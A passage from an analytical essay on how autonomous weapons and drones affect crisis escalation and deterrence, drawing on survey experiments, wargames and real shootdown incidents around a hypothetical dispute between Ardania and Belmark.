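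The strikes are also a poor model of an attack on a state. Pakistan's leaders condemned them in public while privately tolerating many of them, so the government had less reason to retaliate than Belmark would. And a person, not a machine, decided to fire each missile.

### Would "it malfunctioned" calm a rival?

Suppose Ardania says that nobody meant to sink the patrol boat and that its weapon misidentified the boat as a landing craft. If Belmark believes this, the argument from intent applies fully. No experiment appears to have tested such a claim between states, but several have tested a bolder excuse, in which a state denies an attack that everyone can see it carried out.

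In three survey experiments in 2022 and 2023, Americans read a fictional news story in which naval vessels sank two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Witnesses identified the attacker in every version. The attacker's foreign minister claimed responsibility in half of the versions and denied any involvement in the rest.

In the first experiment, with 954 respondents, independent observers said the ships looked Iranian. A denial lowered support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale and support for air strikes by 22 percent. The second, with 477 respondents, made the attacker Qatar, a friendlier country, and the effect was about 50 percent larger. The third, with 492 respondents, made the attacker Iran again and added testimony from crews, satellite images and intelligence from other governments. The effect shrank to less than a quarter of its size in the first and was not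 statistically significant at the usual threshold. In a separate experiment about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland, Americans wanted about the same response whether Russia denied or admitted responsibility.

An implausible denial can work, but it works less well as the evidence grows. In the first experiment, about 32% of the effect came from doubt about who was responsible, 22% from less worry about America's reputation, and 10% from feeling less insulted.

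If Ardania claims a malfunction, it admits that it fired, so it gives up the doubt about the culprit that did most to make the denials effective. The two smaller effects should remain, because Belmark loses less face by letting an accident pass and its people have less reason to feel insulted. The claim should also raise doubt about whether anyone meant to attack, but we can only guess how much that would reduce retaliation until someone runs the experiment.

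*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying several prominent politicians. Russia says the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands military action from its NATO allies. The United States does not want to fight Russia, and the possible malfunction lets it argue that no one is to blame and call for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries instead.

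The claim helps here because the Americans were already looking for a way out. It helps much less with the Turks, who lost the jet. Leys also warns that leaders may still hold a weapon's owner responsible for an accident because they think their credibility depends on retaliating.

Rivals have accepted a claim of malfunction before. In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan, and two days later India blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation and never got one, but it did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three officers. The missile killed nobody, which helped, and a single missile without a warhead made no sense as an attack.

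The United States had less success in 1999, after its bombs killed three Chinese journalists in China's embassy in Belgrade. Washington blamed outdated maps, but many Chinese people refused to believe that so advanced a military could make such a crude mistake. A state that boasts about its AI would have the same trouble. The more Ardania advertises how accurately its weapons pick their targets, the less Belmark will believe that one of them confused a patrol boat with a landing craft. Deaths also make an excuse harder to accept. Allison and colleagues cite research in which Americans tended to assume that heavy civilian casualties were intentional.

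A claim of malfunction is more believable when it is harder to make falsely. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Belmark thinks one in ten such sinkings is a real malfunction, and that Ardania would always say so when it was. If Ardania would also claim a malfunction after half of its deliberate attacks, the claim raises the chance that the malfunction was real only from 10% to about 18%. If Ardania had to let inspectors examine the weapon, and so would risk the lie after only one in 20 deliberate attacks, the same claim would raise the chance to about 69%.

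People seem to discount convenient claims that they can't check. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) let 491 people spend their own money to destroy the earnings of others who had done a counting task, some with AI help. They destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had used AI throughout. They also destroyed more of the earnings of people who reported not using AI than of people whose records showed that they hadn't. The offence was laziness rather than violence, but Ardania's claims about its own software would also be convenient and impossible for others to check.

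The best proof would be the weapon's own records. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has suggested fitting autonomous systems with a "black box" that could be used to explain what they did. But Ardania may not want to show an enemy how its weapon chooses targets, and the records may not survive. In another of Leys's scenarios, an American autonomous aircraft fires first on an autonomous Chinese air-defence system. Both machines and their logs are destroyed, each government accuses the other, and the clash becomes a war.

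If Belmark accepts unproven claims of malfunction, Ardania can abuse them. It could sink a boat on purpose to see how Belmark reacts, call it a glitch, and try again a few months later. Even an honest Ardania would have less reason to spend money on making its weapons safe. Belmark could refuse all excuses and retaliate every time, but then a real malfunction could start a war that neither side wants. Demanding compensation and the withdrawal of the weapon would be a more sensible middle course, since it would penalize a liar without killing anyone over a mistake.

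Belmark also has to believe that the accident won't happen again. In Leys's war, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and then loses the satellites it needs to contact them. Two weeks later the two sides agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that has received no word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans admit that they can't call the submersibles off, and China breaks off the talks. The Chinese negotiators could believe that explanation and still expect to lose more ships.

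## Why is the loss of a machine answered more mildly than the loss of a crew?

In the examples so far, Ardania's machines have killed people. If Belmark instead shoots down an Ardanian reconnaissance drone, Ardania has to decide whether to retaliate. Researchers know much more about this situation than about attacks by machines, though nearly all their evidence is about remotely piloted drones.

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed over its border. Russia denied losing any aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, announced sanctions and took steps to keep Russian tourists away from Turkey. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) explains the difference with a theory of "remote-controlled restraint".

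The theory begins with the familiar worry that leaders can send drones where sending pilots would be politically hard, because no lives are at risk. Ardania will probably fly more missions near Belmark, so Belmark will have more chances to shoot. Lin-Greenberg adds an argument about how Ardania responds when Belmark shoots down a drone.

Ardania's two motives for retaliation, preventing harm and taking revenge, should both be weaker when it loses a machine instead of a crew. It has less harm to prevent, and a heavy strike over a wrecked drone would invite a heavier one in return. Voters are also less likely to call the government weak for letting the loss pass. Few people get angry enough over a machine to accept the risks of revenge.

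Ardania can also pretend that nothing happened. During the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge drones it lost to communist countries, even when those countries displayed the wreckage in their capitals. A government can't do that when the other side is holding its pilot, as the Soviet Union was after it shot down Gary Powers's spy plane in 1960. A summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed as a result. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says the summit would very likely have continued if the plane had been a drone.

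A crisis escalates only if somebody responds forcefully, so a mild response gives both governments a chance to stop. Lin-Greenberg expects a state's restraint to fade if its rival keeps shooting down its drones, and to fade sooner if it has few of them.

### The wargames and the surveys

To test the theory, Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played a US planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander. In the scenario, a missile fired by a hostile country had brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage had landed in the hostile country. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical, and teams could propose any response.

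All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four that had lost a drone did.

Seven teams is a tiny sample, but chance alone would produce this split only about 3% of the time. If the type of plane made no difference, the same three teams would have recommended strikes whichever plane they read about. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven teams read about the crewed plane, and only one of them picks exactly the three that recommended strikes.

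The result was closer than the totals suggest, though. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019), the dissertation the article is based on, reports that one of the drone teams had agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled for a show of force because it feared escalation. If that team had kept to its first plan, chance alone would have produced a result at least as lopsided 4 times in 35, or about 11% of the time.

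The drone teams joked about their loss ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), but they worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak and invite attacks on crewed planes. They proposed condemnation at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later drone flights and more troops on alert.

Teams that had lost a crew sounded angrier. An Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Even so, these teams mostly discussed how to prevent further attacks, and they chose targets that would limit casualties and the risk of a wider war. They never mentioned the price of the aircraft, although an MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator about $4 million.

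In the crewed version of the game, unlike the drone version, people were aboard and all of them died. To separate the effects of these two differences, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US officers and varied whether the rival killed the pilot, captured the pilot, or failed to prevent a rescue. Officers wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the pilot survived.

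The dissertation reports detailed figures from a survey of 78 officers and another of 1,609 members of the American public. In both scenarios, a rival shoots down a US reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace, and respondents choose one of five responses. The table shows how many chose a military response, either a show of force or a limited air strike on the missile site.

| What the rival shot down | Officers | Public |
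|---|---|---|
| Crewed plane, pilot killed | 81% | 47% |
| Crewed plane, pilot captured | 68% | 50% |
| Crewed plane, pilot rescued | 53% | 36% |
| Drone | 37% | 20% |

Among the public, the gap between responses to a dead pilot and a lost drone is 27 points, and 16 of those points remain when the pilot returns safely. More than half of the difference therefore comes from someone having been aboard. Lin-Greenberg suggests that respondents see the attack as proof that the rival was willing to kill, and regard the pilot's survival as luck. The officers' answers follow a similar pattern, but the middle figures are rough because each group had only about 20 officers.

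Capturing a pilot seems to risk escalation about as much as killing one. In February 2019 Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter jet and captured its pilot, and India reportedly threatened to fire missiles. Pakistan released the pilot before India could carry out the threat.

### Why not shoot the drone down?

If Ardania won't fight over a drone, Belmark can anticipate that and shoot one down at little risk. Lin-Greenberg calls the result "amplified aggression" and tested it by putting Americans in a position like Belmark's.

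In this experiment, an armed foreign aircraft approaches a coalition base in the Middle East and ignores radio calls. Half of the 78 officers read that the aircraft was a crewed Su-25 attack jet, and the other half read that it was a Shahed 129 attack drone. Asked for the strongest response they thought appropriate, 51% of the officers who read about the drone chose to shoot it down, compared with 10% of those who read about the jet. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 36% for the drone and 9% for the jet.

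The corresponding wargame suggests why. All three teams facing the jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a lost or defecting pilot or a broken radio. The four teams facing the drone were quicker to assume an attack, and only one of them openly discussed whether shooting it down might escalate the crisis. Some of the difference was practical. A fighter pilot pointed out that there is nobody aboard a drone to notice warning shots.

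After the game, players described shooting down a drone as harmless because it killed nobody. They seem to have assumed that the rival would feel the same way about its drones as they did about theirs. If Belmark's commanders assume this about a government that cares a great deal about its drones, they may start a fight by firing a shot they thought was harmless.

### More incidents or worse ones?

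Drones should therefore lead to more incidents but milder responses, and total escalation depends on which effect is larger. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collected figures for each step in 2016 and published them in 2017 in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*.

CNAS recruited 259 Americans online and told them that their country, or a close ally, was in an important territorial dispute. Half answered three questions about drones, and the other half answered the same questions about crewed aircraft. Would they approve of sending the aircraft into the disputed territory, with a 50% chance of losing it? Would they approve of shooting down the rival's aircraft there? If the rival shot down one of theirs, would they approve of shooting down the next military plane the rival sent, crewed or not?

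| Step | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send it into disputed territory | 52% | about 42% |
| Shoot down the rival's | 72% | 45% |
| Escalate after losing one | 23% | 64% |
| All three multiplied together | 8.6% | 12.1% |

If each share in the survey were the chance that a state takes that step, Ardania would send a drone 52% of the time, Belmark would shoot it down in 72% of those cases, and Ardania would escalate after 23% of those shootdowns. Multiplied together, these give an 8.6% chance of escalation, compared with 12.1% for a crewed aircraft. Drones would cause about twice as many shootdowns (37% against 19%) but about 30% less escalation. Drones would still lead to less escalation as long as at least 46% of people would escalate over a lost crew, and in this survey 64% would.

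However, the 42% may be wrong. CNAS wrote that support for deployment "dropped by 10 percent" when the aircraft had a crew, but it may have meant that support dropped *to* about 10%. It called the 27-point gap on the second question "much smaller" than the deployment gap. It also called the deployment gap statistically significant, which a 10-point gap would not be with about 130 people in each group. If support dropped to about 10%, the total for crewed aircraft is only 2.9%, a third of the total for drones, and drones would be more dangerous even if everybody wanted to escalate over a lost crew.

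The answers from Lin-Greenberg's officers also suggest that a drone intrusion is more likely than a crewed one to lead to a shootdown and then a military response. Of the officers, 51% would shoot down an intruding drone and 37% would respond militarily to losing one. For crewed aircraft the figures are 10% and 81%. Multiplying each pair gives 19% for drones and 8% for crewed aircraft, and the extra flights that drones make possible would widen the gap. The result differs from the CNAS table mainly because the officers could choose to intercept the crewed jet or fire warning shots, so few wanted to kill its pilot, while CNAS respondents could only approve or disapprove of shooting it down. Real air forces have the milder options, so the officers' answers are probably more realistic on this point.

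These totals are not forecasts, because the share of people who approve of an act is not the chance that a government will do it. If governments followed the majority in the CNAS survey, they would send the drone and shoot down the rival's, but they would not respond to the loss of their own and would never send the crewed plane. Escalation would be zero in both cases.

The steps aren't independent either. People who approved of American drone strikes on extremists were more likely to approve of all three steps, so a government bold enough to send an aircraft is probably also more willing than average to retaliate. The sum also weights every escalation equally, although Ardania would presumably do less damage in revenge for a drone than for a crew.

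People in other countries may not respond to the loss of a drone as Americans do. CNAS put the same questions to 263 Indians, who were much more willing than Americans to escalate over a lost drone. Whether the aircraft had a crew made no statistically significant difference to their support for shooting it down or for escalating. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has accustomed Indians to border clashes. CNAS also surveyed 656 people recruited for their knowledge of military affairs. They largely agreed with the American public, but those who had served in the military were more willing than the others to escalate over a drone.

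The surveys support the claim that a given shootdown is less likely to escalate if nobody is aboard, but they don't show that more drones will mean less escalation overall. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) says that drones do not prevent war, and that leaders who regard them as cheap may get into more confrontations.

### What happened in real shootdowns

Real incidents mostly fit the pattern. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone that cost $130 million. President Trump said that nobody had been in it, and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack. But Trump said he had called off air strikes at the last minute, after learning that they might kill about 150 people, so American restraint was not automatic.

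The Turkish case has a similar complication. Russia never admitted that the first aircraft was its own, so it had no public loss to avenge, whereas nobody could deny that the jet was Russian. Turkey avoided a war over the jet, but Graef and Oliker (2025) note in *A Three-Body Problem* that Russia kept flying over Turkish territory, relations deteriorated sharply, and Turkey eventually backed down.

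That experience may help explain what NATO did in September 2025, when at least 19 Russian drones flew into Poland. Polish and allied forces shot down up to four of them, the first time NATO had destroyed Russian drones over a member's territory. Ten days later, three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO intercepted them without firing, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. Russia initially denied both incursions. Denying the first left it with no reason to retaliate for the lost drones, much as in 2015.

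The comparison is imperfect because pilots can see an interceptor and turn back, while a drone that has lost its way keeps flying. But it matches the officers' answers. Half said they would shoot down the drone, and hardly any said they would shoot down the jet.

NATO members have kept treating drones this way. In November 2026 allied jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). Later that month Poland detected a Russian drone in its airspace and cleared its forces to destroy it, but held fire when the drone turned east (Vivdych, *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*, 2026). Three days later, Latvia sent up an interceptor drone against an intruder whose origin it could not establish (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

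These incidents also show that shooting down a drone carries risks. One of the missiles fired over Lithuania missed, and the military later found pieces of it on the ground. The drone may not have been Russian. According to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026), a military official thought it might have gone astray during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia. It is clear who owns a fighter jet with a pilot in it. Graef and Oliker warn that if a state blames the wrong country for a drone and responds forcefully, each side may come to see the other as the aggressor.

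They also think that Russia may use incursions to see how NATO responds and to unsettle the public in countries that support Ukraine. A mild reaction makes this less risky for Russia. On 20 November 2026 two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland, and PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) reported that Poland's prime minister called it a likely provocation. If Poland and its allies only protest each time, Russia has little reason to stop.

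Iran's behaviour supports the idea that rivals learn what they can get away with. It reportedly tried to shoot down an American Predator in 2012, and the United States answered with diplomatic notes and fighter escorts. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times that Iran still harassed American drones afterwards but had not tried to shoot down a crewed aircraft. Iran destroyed the Navy drone in 2019.

By July 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran had shot down 30 Reapers, according to a US official cited in ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* reported that it brought down at least two more American drones in September. These losses show that a state with a large fleet will keep flying drones after losses that it would hardly accept among its pilots. They can't show whether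 losing a drone would start a war, because the war had already begun.

### What if the lost machine is autonomous?

Nobody seems to have repeated the shootdown experiments with an autonomous aircraft. In the existing experiments, people respond more mildly when the aircraft has no crew, and neither an autonomous drone nor a remotely piloted one carries one. So Ardania should be about as calm about losing either, except probably when it doesn't want Belmark to have the wreckage. A player in Lin-Greenberg's wargame said the United States could send special forces after the wreckage of an extremely sensitive aircraft, or bomb the wreckage, despite the risk of escalation. The team decided that a Predator wasn't worth that risk. An autonomous aircraft may carry the software that chooses its targets, and Ardania might raid Belmark's territory to keep Belmark's engineers from studying that software.

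Belmark may also be quicker to shoot. When a remotely piloted drone strays over the border, Belmark can call Ardania and ask it to turn the drone around, as one team in the wargames planned to do. That works only if somebody in Ardania can still control the aircraft. If Belmark doubts that anyone can, it has little reason to wait for an answer. Ardania's restraint also depends on its leaders having time to think about the loss, which they won't have if the drone is programmed to shoot back.

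Lin-Greenberg argues in his book that a drone attack offends a state's honour less than an attack by a crew, and so provokes a weaker response. His findings on AI are different. According to MIT Better World, security experts were more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI made an error that killed their troops than when a human analyst made the error. He suspects that they were angry at the rival for leaving a life-or-death decision to a machine.

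That experiment involved a mistake in analysis, not a weapon that chose its own target. But it is direct evidence that Belmark would be no more likely to forgive the sinking of its patrol boat if software had picked the boat by mistake.

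## Does sending machines instead of people signal weak resolve?

Suppose Ardania replaces the 500 soldiers on its island with armed drones and guns that people on the mainland control. Belmark may conclude that Ardania no longer cares enough about the island to risk lives for it, but also that Ardania can now defend it indefinitely. If Ardania treats the loss of a drone as unimportant, Belmark will remember that the next time Ardania makes a threat.

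### What a bluffer would not do

A government that would never fight for the island has good reason to say it would, because the threat alone may keep Belmark away. Belmark therefore looks for actions a bluffer would not take. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon sorted these into sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs by spending money up front that it can't recover, and ties its hands by creating a penalty it will suffer only if it backs down, such as losing voters.

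A made-up example shows how much a state must spend on a signal for its rival to believe it. Only Ardania's leaders know how many points the island is worth to them. They would lose 40 points by fighting a war, whether or not they won, and they would have an 80% chance of winning. They will fight only if 80% of the island's value is more than 40, so they must value it at more than 50. Leaders who value it at 45 would give it up rather than fight, but they would gladly spend 30 points on a show of force that scared Belmark off, since they would still come out 15 points ahead. So Belmark can't trust a show of force that uses 30 points. It can trust one that uses 50, because nobody who would refuse to fight would spend that much.

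Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, which carries no penalty if the threat works, even though it makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that the model's logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case, and he treated this as a puzzle.

The best-known way to tie a country's hands is Thomas Schelling's tripwire. During the Cold War the Western powers kept up to 12,000 troops in West Berlin, about 7,000 of them American, too few to stop the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote. Their deaths would have left Washington no graceful way to stay out of the war, and the Soviets knew it. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, point out that a tripwire force also sinks costs, because a state has to pay for the troops whether or not anyone attacks them.

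By this reasoning, machines make a poor garrison because they cost little to send and, if Belmark destroys them, Ardania's leaders can abandon the island having lost only equipment. The experiments on lost aircraft are consistent with this, since people wanted a milder response when nobody had been aboard.

### The case for cheap force

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argued the opposite in 2014 in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*. She wrote that a costly signal, such as sending troops, shows that a state is willing to start fighting but not that it will carry on. Ardania's voters may support sending soldiers, then turn against the war when some are killed. If Belmark expects that, it can hold out. It has less reason to hold out against drones, because Ardania could keep sending them for years without losing anyone. Drones are also cheaper to buy and run. Zegart put the price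 of a Reaper drone at about $12 million, a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and the cost of keeping one American service member in Afghanistan at $2.1 million a year.

Zegart later added an argument from criminology, where researchers have found that people respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Red-light cameras with low fines, for example, reduced violations more than extra police patrols and higher fines did. A drone that can wait over a target for hours and then hit it precisely may frighten an enemy leader more than a larger attack that may never come.

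Between 2015 and 2017, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign officers studying at the US National Defense University and Naval War College to find out how military professionals judge such threats. (The CNAS survey on shooting down drones also had 259 respondents, but they were Americans recruited online.) The officers rated the importance of different considerations on a seven-point scale, and 80% expected 50 countries or fewer to have armed drones within a decade. Zegart concluded from the survey that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed and that drones can show resolve in new ways.

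The officers were a better sample for this question than students or the general public, but they were still answering questions at a college. Zegart acknowledged that a survey can't reproduce the stakes of a real conflict. Their countries were presumably on good terms with Washington, since it was educating them, so they were not the people whom American drones would threaten. (Zegart was also on the board of Kratos, a company that makes combat drones, when the results appeared.)

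Zegart limited the claim to fast, stealthy drones that were still in development. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, it applies best when a state with armed drones confronts a state without them. Zegart also expected the targets of such threats to develop countermeasures, and Iran has already shot down many older drones.

Another political scientist, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, has argued that cheap threats make it hard for a powerful state to get its way. If Ardania loses almost nothing by making a threat or carrying it out, Belmark learns very little about how much Ardania would endure if its losses grew. Belmark may then try to inflict greater losses, perhaps by sabotaging the bases that the drones fly from.

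### Weak rivals and strong ones

Sterbenz and Trager offer a way to settle the disagreement, arguing that the losses a signal imposes on its sender only have to be large relative to those of the war it threatens. The table extends the example above to a case where Belmark can bombard Ardania's ports, with the chance of winning still at 80%. Using machines saves Ardania 32 points in lives, but it loses 60 points to the bombardment whether people or machines do the fighting.

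| Who fights for Ardania | Can Belmark hit Ardania's ports? | Cost of war to Ardania | What a convincing signal must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | No | 40 | 50 |
| Machines | No | 8 | 10 |
| Soldiers | Yes | 100 | 125 |
| Machines | Yes | 68 | 85 |

If Belmark can't hit back, sending a squadron of machines is only a weak signal of Ardania's resolve, but that is enough, because everybody can see that Ardania would fight even for something it barely wanted. Zegart is right about this case. If Belmark can hit back, war would be terrible for Ardania even if none of its soldiers went near the front, so sending a few cheap machines proves little about its resolve. Sterbenz and Trager's extreme example of this second case is a pair of nuclear powers.

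They also expect risking soldiers to become a stronger signal between equals as using machines becomes normal. Once Ardania can send a machine, sending a person becomes a deliberate choice. The reverse should also hold, and a rival would notice if a state stopped sending people.

Sterbenz and Trager think that strong states able to make threats at little risk to themselves will rely more on their reputation for carrying threats out, which makes it harder for either side to back down and so makes war more likely. Strong states may also start to threaten weak neighbours over disputes that they used to ignore. All of this comes from theory, without data, and it assumes that Belmark can judge how much Ardania would lose in a war.

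### Do dead soldiers commit a country to war?

The comparison so far assumes that a human tripwire works. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, also political scientists, think it usually doesn't. One reason is that a country can lose soldiers and still stay out of a war. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people. President Roosevelt did not retaliate, and navy recruitment fell by 15%. The United States eventually withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1983 and 1993.

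The other reason is that the attacker may win too quickly for the deaths to change the outcome. If Belmark overruns the island in a day and digs in, Ardania may want revenge but still decide that retaking the island isn't worth it. In a 2016 RAND wargame, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga in about 60 hours.

Reiter and Poast also think the Berlin garrison gets too much credit for deterring an invasion, because Soviet and East German records show no plan to invade West Berlin. Their best evidence that the size of a force matters comes from Korea. The North did not attack in 1949, when a large American force was in the South, but attacked in 1950, when only a small one remained. However, other things changed in between, including the Communist victory in China and Stalin's willingness to approve the invasion.

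Survey experiments mostly support their first reason. In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found that attacks on troops stationed abroad raised Americans' support for escalation only modestly. Their article *The tripwire effect* (2023) describes the effect as far weaker than analysts and policymakers commonly assume.

In an experiment excerpted in Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea…* (2018), Americans were about 3 percentage points more likely to support defending a country if they read that US troops were stationed there. The effect was the same for a few thousand troops as for tens of thousands. An alliance treaty added about 5 points.

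Deaths do have some effect. An article that Vandenbroeck reproduces describes a survey of 2,000 members of the American public and 700 former policymakers, conducted while Joe Biden was president. Respondents imagined that China had attacked a US aircraft carrier near an allied country. Among those who read that nobody had died, 51% supported striking back, compared with 57% of those who read that 250 sailors had died. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points in groups this size, so the deaths probably mattered, but just over half of respondents supported striking back even without them.

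If dead soldiers add only a few points of support, Ardania loses little by bringing its 500 soldiers home. Deterrence then depends on whether the force on the island can stop a landing, which good machines may do better than a token garrison. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev has pointed out that military preparations can also commit a state to fight by making war more attractive than backing down. If the new guns raised Ardania's chance of winning from 80% to 100%, its leaders would be willing to fight for an island worth 40 points rather than the 50 they required before, even if no soldiers had died.

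However, these experiments probably understate what Ardania would give up. The carrier had a crew in both versions of the story, so the survey measured only the effect of deaths, not the effect of having people aboard. Lin-Greenberg's survey on lost aircraft measured both, and more than half of the public's extra support for a military response remained when the pilot came home safely. So Ardania would also give up the support for retaliation that an attack on its soldiers creates even if they all survive.

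The motive for retaliating also matters, and the experiments disagree about it. Musgrave and Ward found that their respondents seemed to want revenge more than they cared about reputation. In the carrier survey, by contrast, 36% of the public called revenge a very important factor, while 53% of those who wanted to strike back after the deaths said that America needed to use force to protect its international reputation. If revenge is the stronger motive, a garrison of machines commits Ardania to very little, since there is nobody to avenge. If reputation is stronger, Belmark would humiliate Ardania by destroying the machines, and Ardania might feel obliged to respond.

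Whether a tripwire deters also depends entirely on what the rival believes. Belmark's generals may think that Ardania would go to war over 500 dead soldiers even if Ardanian voters would not support it, and we can't learn what those generals think by surveying Ardanians.

### What allies make of it

A state that protects an ally has to convince the ally as well as the enemy. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg argued during Donald Trump's first term that drones and ship-based air defences could reassure NATO's eastern members more than small deployments of ground troops. Their reasoning resembles Zegart's. An ally that doubts an American president's commitment may fear that the president will withdraw soldiers in a crisis, but there is less pressure to withdraw weapons that put few Americans at risk.

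Drones can also signal weak resolve, since they are easy to fly home and a president who leaves them to be destroyed loses little. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg's interviews give their proposal only qualified support. Former senior officials from the Baltic states told them that advanced weapons raised their confidence, but so did American "skin in the game". One former Estonian official said that such weapons make tripwire forces more effective, which is a reason to have both. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg also concede that a permanent American base would be the ideal signal. A comment on their later research, *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, describes reassurance as a product of resolve and capability. In those terms, token troops contribute mostly resolve and drones mostly capability.

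The war in Ukraine has made the choice more urgent. Stijnman (2026), in *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives*, argues that drones and sensors have cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from days to minutes. NATO plans to expand its battlegroups in the Baltic states from 1,000–1,500 troops to brigades of 3,000–5,000, but Stijnman, a Dutch army officer, thinks the brigades would still be too small to stop an invasion but large enough to make an attractive first target. The troops show the alliance's commitment, but they may also tempt Russia to strike quickly.

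Stijnman, an officer who thinks the troops are dangerously exposed, still recommends keeping "a limited but credible human presence" alongside dispersed systems that are hard to detect. This is a professional judgement about what Moscow and the Baltic governments would conclude if all the troops were replaced, and Stijnman did not test it on either.

### What autonomy adds

Most of these arguments apply to any uncrewed weapon, because a remotely piloted drone keeps its owner's soldiers out of danger as well as an autonomous one does. Autonomy does strengthen the argument about endurance, because an autonomous aircraft needs fewer operators and can keep working when Belmark jams the radio link. But Belmark also has to interpret Ardania's decision to let a machine choose targets.

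Belmark may see the use of machines as a sign of technical strength. If it thinks the software makes Ardania more likely to win, it should also think Ardania is more willing to fight. But Belmark can't tell how good the software is from satellite photos, the way it can spot a barracks. In the CSIS games, players' choices did not clearly change when they learned how capable a rival's AI was.

Belmark may instead see leaders who don't want to be responsible for what happens. Schelling thought the Berlin garrison worked because it left no graceful way out. A weapon that picks its own targets gives Ardania one, because Ardania can blame a malfunction and withdraw after any clash. Belmark might then push harder, expecting Ardania to take the excuse. Belmark might also be angrier if the weapon killed someone, as the security experts in Lin-Greenberg's AI experiment seem to have been.

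Belmark may instead conclude that Ardania is so determined to keep the island that it will accept some loss of control. Leaders who cared little about the island would not risk letting a machine start a war over it, so running that risk is a costly signal in Fearon's sense. It is also brinkmanship, which means pressuring a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster. The players in RAND's game who changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve apparently expected the other side to notice. But the signal works only if Belmark believes that Ardania understands the risk. If Belmark thinks Ardania's leaders trust their software too much, it will see the risk as a sign of carelessness rather than resolve.

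## Is a threat more believable when a machine will carry it out?

Thomas Schelling used brinkmanship, the deliberate raising of a shared risk, to solve a problem with nuclear threats. Suppose Ardania and Belmark both have nuclear weapons, and Ardania threatens to destroy Belmark's capital if Belmark lands on the island. Belmark would destroy Ardania's capital in retaliation, so Ardania's leaders would be mad to carry out the threat. Belmark knows this, so it may land anyway.

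The same doubt has troubled real governments. Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied the history of nuclear threats and found little evidence that such threats achieve anything beyond self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its new nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

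Schelling imagined two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can believably threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to get away from the edge. In a made-up example, Belmark values a landing at 30 points and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If Ardania can create a 5% chance of war, Belmark's expected loss from war is 50 points, more than the landing is worth, so Belmark should stay home even if Ardania hasn't promised war.

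Leaders can raise the risk of a launch by putting missiles on high alert, letting junior officers launch them, staking their reputation on a public threat, or acting crazy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that in all these cases, unless something breaks, a person still has to choose to launch and may refuse. A computer won't refuse unless someone has programmed it to. They quote Dan Reiter, a critic of the tripwire, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Handing the launch to a computer is therefore an extreme way of tying one's hands, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken while the other driver watches.

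### What the Dead Hand did

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its planners feared that an American strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation, so they developed Perimeter, which became known as the Dead Hand. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

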